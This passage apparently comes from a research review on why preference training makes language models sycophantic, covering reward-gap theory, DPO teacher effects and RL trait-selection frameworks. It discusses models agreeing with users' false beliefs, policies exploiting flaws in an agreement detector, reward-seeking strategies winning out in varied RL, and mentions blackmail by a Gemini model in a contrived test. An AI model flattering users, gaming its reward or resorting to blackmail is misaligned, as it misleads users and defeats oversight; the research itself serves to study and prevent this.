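Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing response. This average can be negative even when judges prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose judges prefer 90% of the agreeing responses to a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% only 1% of the time. They then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because they reject the other 10% so strongly. Very weak pressure would therefore reduce agreement. At β = 1, the optimal policy would instead raise it from 50% to 57%, because by then the policy would rarely produce the badly rated responses.

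The judges may be biased because they like supportive answers or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make sycophancy worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as with the thumbs-up clicks used in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

They also derive a correction to the reward that keeps the policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference policy does. Among the policies that meet this limit, training with the corrected reward produces the one with the smallest KL from the ordinary optimum. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief. The penalty is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, and zero otherwise. In the example at β = 0.5, subtracting 0.86 brings agreement back from 84.8% to 50%. The right penalty depends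 on β, so a value chosen at one level of pressure can be too small at another.

The paper proves that this correction is optimal but does not test it in training. The correction requires a detector for agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user objects to the model's answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

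The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so larger reward models did not remove the problem.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n to a different model, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. A PPO-trained version of the same model was also more sycophantic than the supervised one.

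The best-of-n result is partly a consistency check, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. It still shows that the average gap on one model's responses predicts the direction of change on another's, even though the theory guarantees this only under weak pressure. The PPO result is weaker evidence. It compares two checkpoints over all prompts, and the reward gap favoured correction on most prompts. Sycophancy still rose overall, so either the increases on the remaining prompts were larger than the decreases on the others, or PPO departed from the prediction.

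The measured gap may also reflect style. The two instructions could produce answers that differ in length, confidence or warmth, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The gap between instructed responses also may not match the gap between responses the model would give without those instructions.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Studies of open models disagree about how much preference training increases sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, evaluated three models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Their three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure (SycEval), mirrors the user's opinions (Perez), and flatters or avoids challenging a user who asks for advice (ELEPHANT). The table gives the scores before and after preference training, which used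 DPO for OLMo and Tülu and a related method, APO, for SmolLM3.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Perez | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which raised OLMo's tendency to mirror opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are the main sources of sycophancy.

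This is consistent with the covariance account, which allows preference training to change behaviour in opposite directions on different prompts. If agreement rose by 20 points on 35% of prompts and fell by 10 points on the rest, the average would rise by only half a point. A small average change can therefore hide a large effect on the prompts where agreement earns a higher reward.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised training and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final reinforcement learning stage.

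On SycEval, by contrast, DPO raised OLMo's score by only 3.3 points. The high starting score does not explain this difference, because optimization acts on the odds of a trait, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.15 on SycEval, compared with 3.5 in the test by Blank and colleagues. SycEval uses mathematical and medical questions and up to four escalating rebuttals, so the two tests may measure different habits even though both count abandoned correct answers.

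### Amount of pressure or type of objective

Much of the rise comes from how OLMo's developers built the preference data. In about half of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen response and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%, below the 12% measured before DPO. They also trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers, and the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

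Training on the same responses with the labels reversed moved the trait the other way, so the amount of pressure cannot explain this change of direction. Results from Tülu 3 also suggest that the data is responsible. Its original DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy, but DPO more than doubled sycophancy when Qwen pairs replaced the original responses.

The type of objective also seems to matter. Six other contrastive methods, which learn from both chosen and rejected responses, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

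There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the reward $\log(p_C/p_R)$. The optimal DPO policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Supervised training instead trains the student to reproduce $p_C$. Suppose the chosen model agrees with false beliefs 45% of the time, the rejected model 2% and the student 12%. Perfect imitation would take the student to 45%. With β = 1, the DPO optimum would take it to 85%, because it multiplies the student's odds by the ratio of the chosen model's odds to the rejected model's. A contrastive method can therefore make the student more sycophantic than either of the other models, and a smaller β increases this overshoot.

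Even so, a higher rate of sycophancy after DPO than after supervised training could be due to the type of objective or the amount of pressure. The supervised model may have moved less, or moved further in ways unrelated to agreement. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to plot sycophancy against KL from the same starting checkpoint throughout both kinds of training. If the DPO runs were more sycophantic at every KL, the objective would be responsible; if the curves coincided, the difference would come from how far each run moved. The evidence is strong that the contrast between the teachers sets the direction of the change in sycophancy, but weaker on how much of its size is due to the objective.

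OLMo's preference data contain almost no examples of sycophantic agreement. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11, none of which shows such agreement. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe linked to sycophancy had little effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised training. However, a dataset's average score can miss a signal that lies in the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

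Teacher models can also pass on traits through supervised training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted behaviours in a Gemini model: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both behaviours, while deleting the prompts did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. This kind of transfer does not require a contrastive objective, though one may strengthen it.

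These findings also show a limit of the covariance formula, which assumes that a reward on one prompt has no effect on behaviour on other prompts. In OLMo, however, training on ordinary requests changed how the model reacts to objections. Predicting this would require knowing how the reward implied by the data extends to kinds of prompts that the data barely contain.

### From an ideal optimum to real updates

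Gradient training also differs from the ideal optimum because some changes are easier for a network to learn than others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning for reasoning. It splits the covariance between a trait and the reward into one part for each independent way that small weight changes can alter the policy, plus a remainder from policy changes that they cannot produce. A gradient update multiplies each part by how strongly the policy responds to weight changes of that kind, and the remainder has no effect.

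The trait can therefore move in the opposite direction from its covariance with the reward. Suppose the covariance is −1, the sum of two parts, +1 and −2. If the policy is ten times as responsive in the first part as in the second, the parts contribute +10 and −2, and the trait rises. *Steepest Paths First* tested this calculation on response length, using only the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. The calculation correctly predicted whether responses would initially become longer or shorter in all three settings.

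*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework, developed by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, relates changes in how often a model shows a trait to the training pressures that cause them. It expresses these pressures as measurable quantities, so researchers can test explanations that they would otherwise debate only in words. Its developers checked it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models of different sizes.

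One prediction is that more varied training, at the same total compute, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Suppose training can raise the log-weight of a strategy that earns reward by a total of 10 nats, split evenly across the environments. In a single environment, a narrow trick and a general strategy both gain 10 nats, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gains 1 nat, while the general strategy still gains 10. The general strategy can then overtake a trick that was initially up to about 8,000 times as common.

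The framework concerns reinforcement learning, so it applies most directly to online preference training with a reward model, such as PPO. One reward model usually scores every kind of prompt, so the policy could exploit a flaw such as a bias toward agreement on almost any prompt. A wider range of prompts would then favor exploiting such a flaw over tricks that work on only one kind of prompt. This extrapolates from the prediction about environments, and it may not hold if a reward model's errors vary too much between prompts. Results about reinforcement learning also may not carry over to offline methods such as DPO.

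### What one trait leaves out

Sycophancy can rise from 12% to 32% with as little as 0.14 nats of KL. If a policy 10 nats from its reference shows this rise, almost 99% of its KL could come from other changes. A stable trait doesn't put an upper limit on KL either, since a policy's rate of agreement can stay constant while its factual accuracy collapses.

The choice of test also matters, because related behaviours can move in opposite directions and a result for one may not hold for another. Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, by 5.8 points, but more likely to mirror the user's opinions, by 7.2 points.

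Rare behaviours are easy to miss even with the right test. If a behaviour occurs in one response out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test responses will contain no example of it. Optimization can multiply the odds of such a behaviour many times over before an ordinary evaluation detects it.

Penalizing a measured trait can also change what the measurement means. With a perfect detector, the correction by Shapira and colleagues keeps the rate of open agreement at its original level but leaves the reward for every other response unchanged. If the reward model also favors answers that avoid the subject, or that praise the user without correcting the error, training will still make those answers more common.
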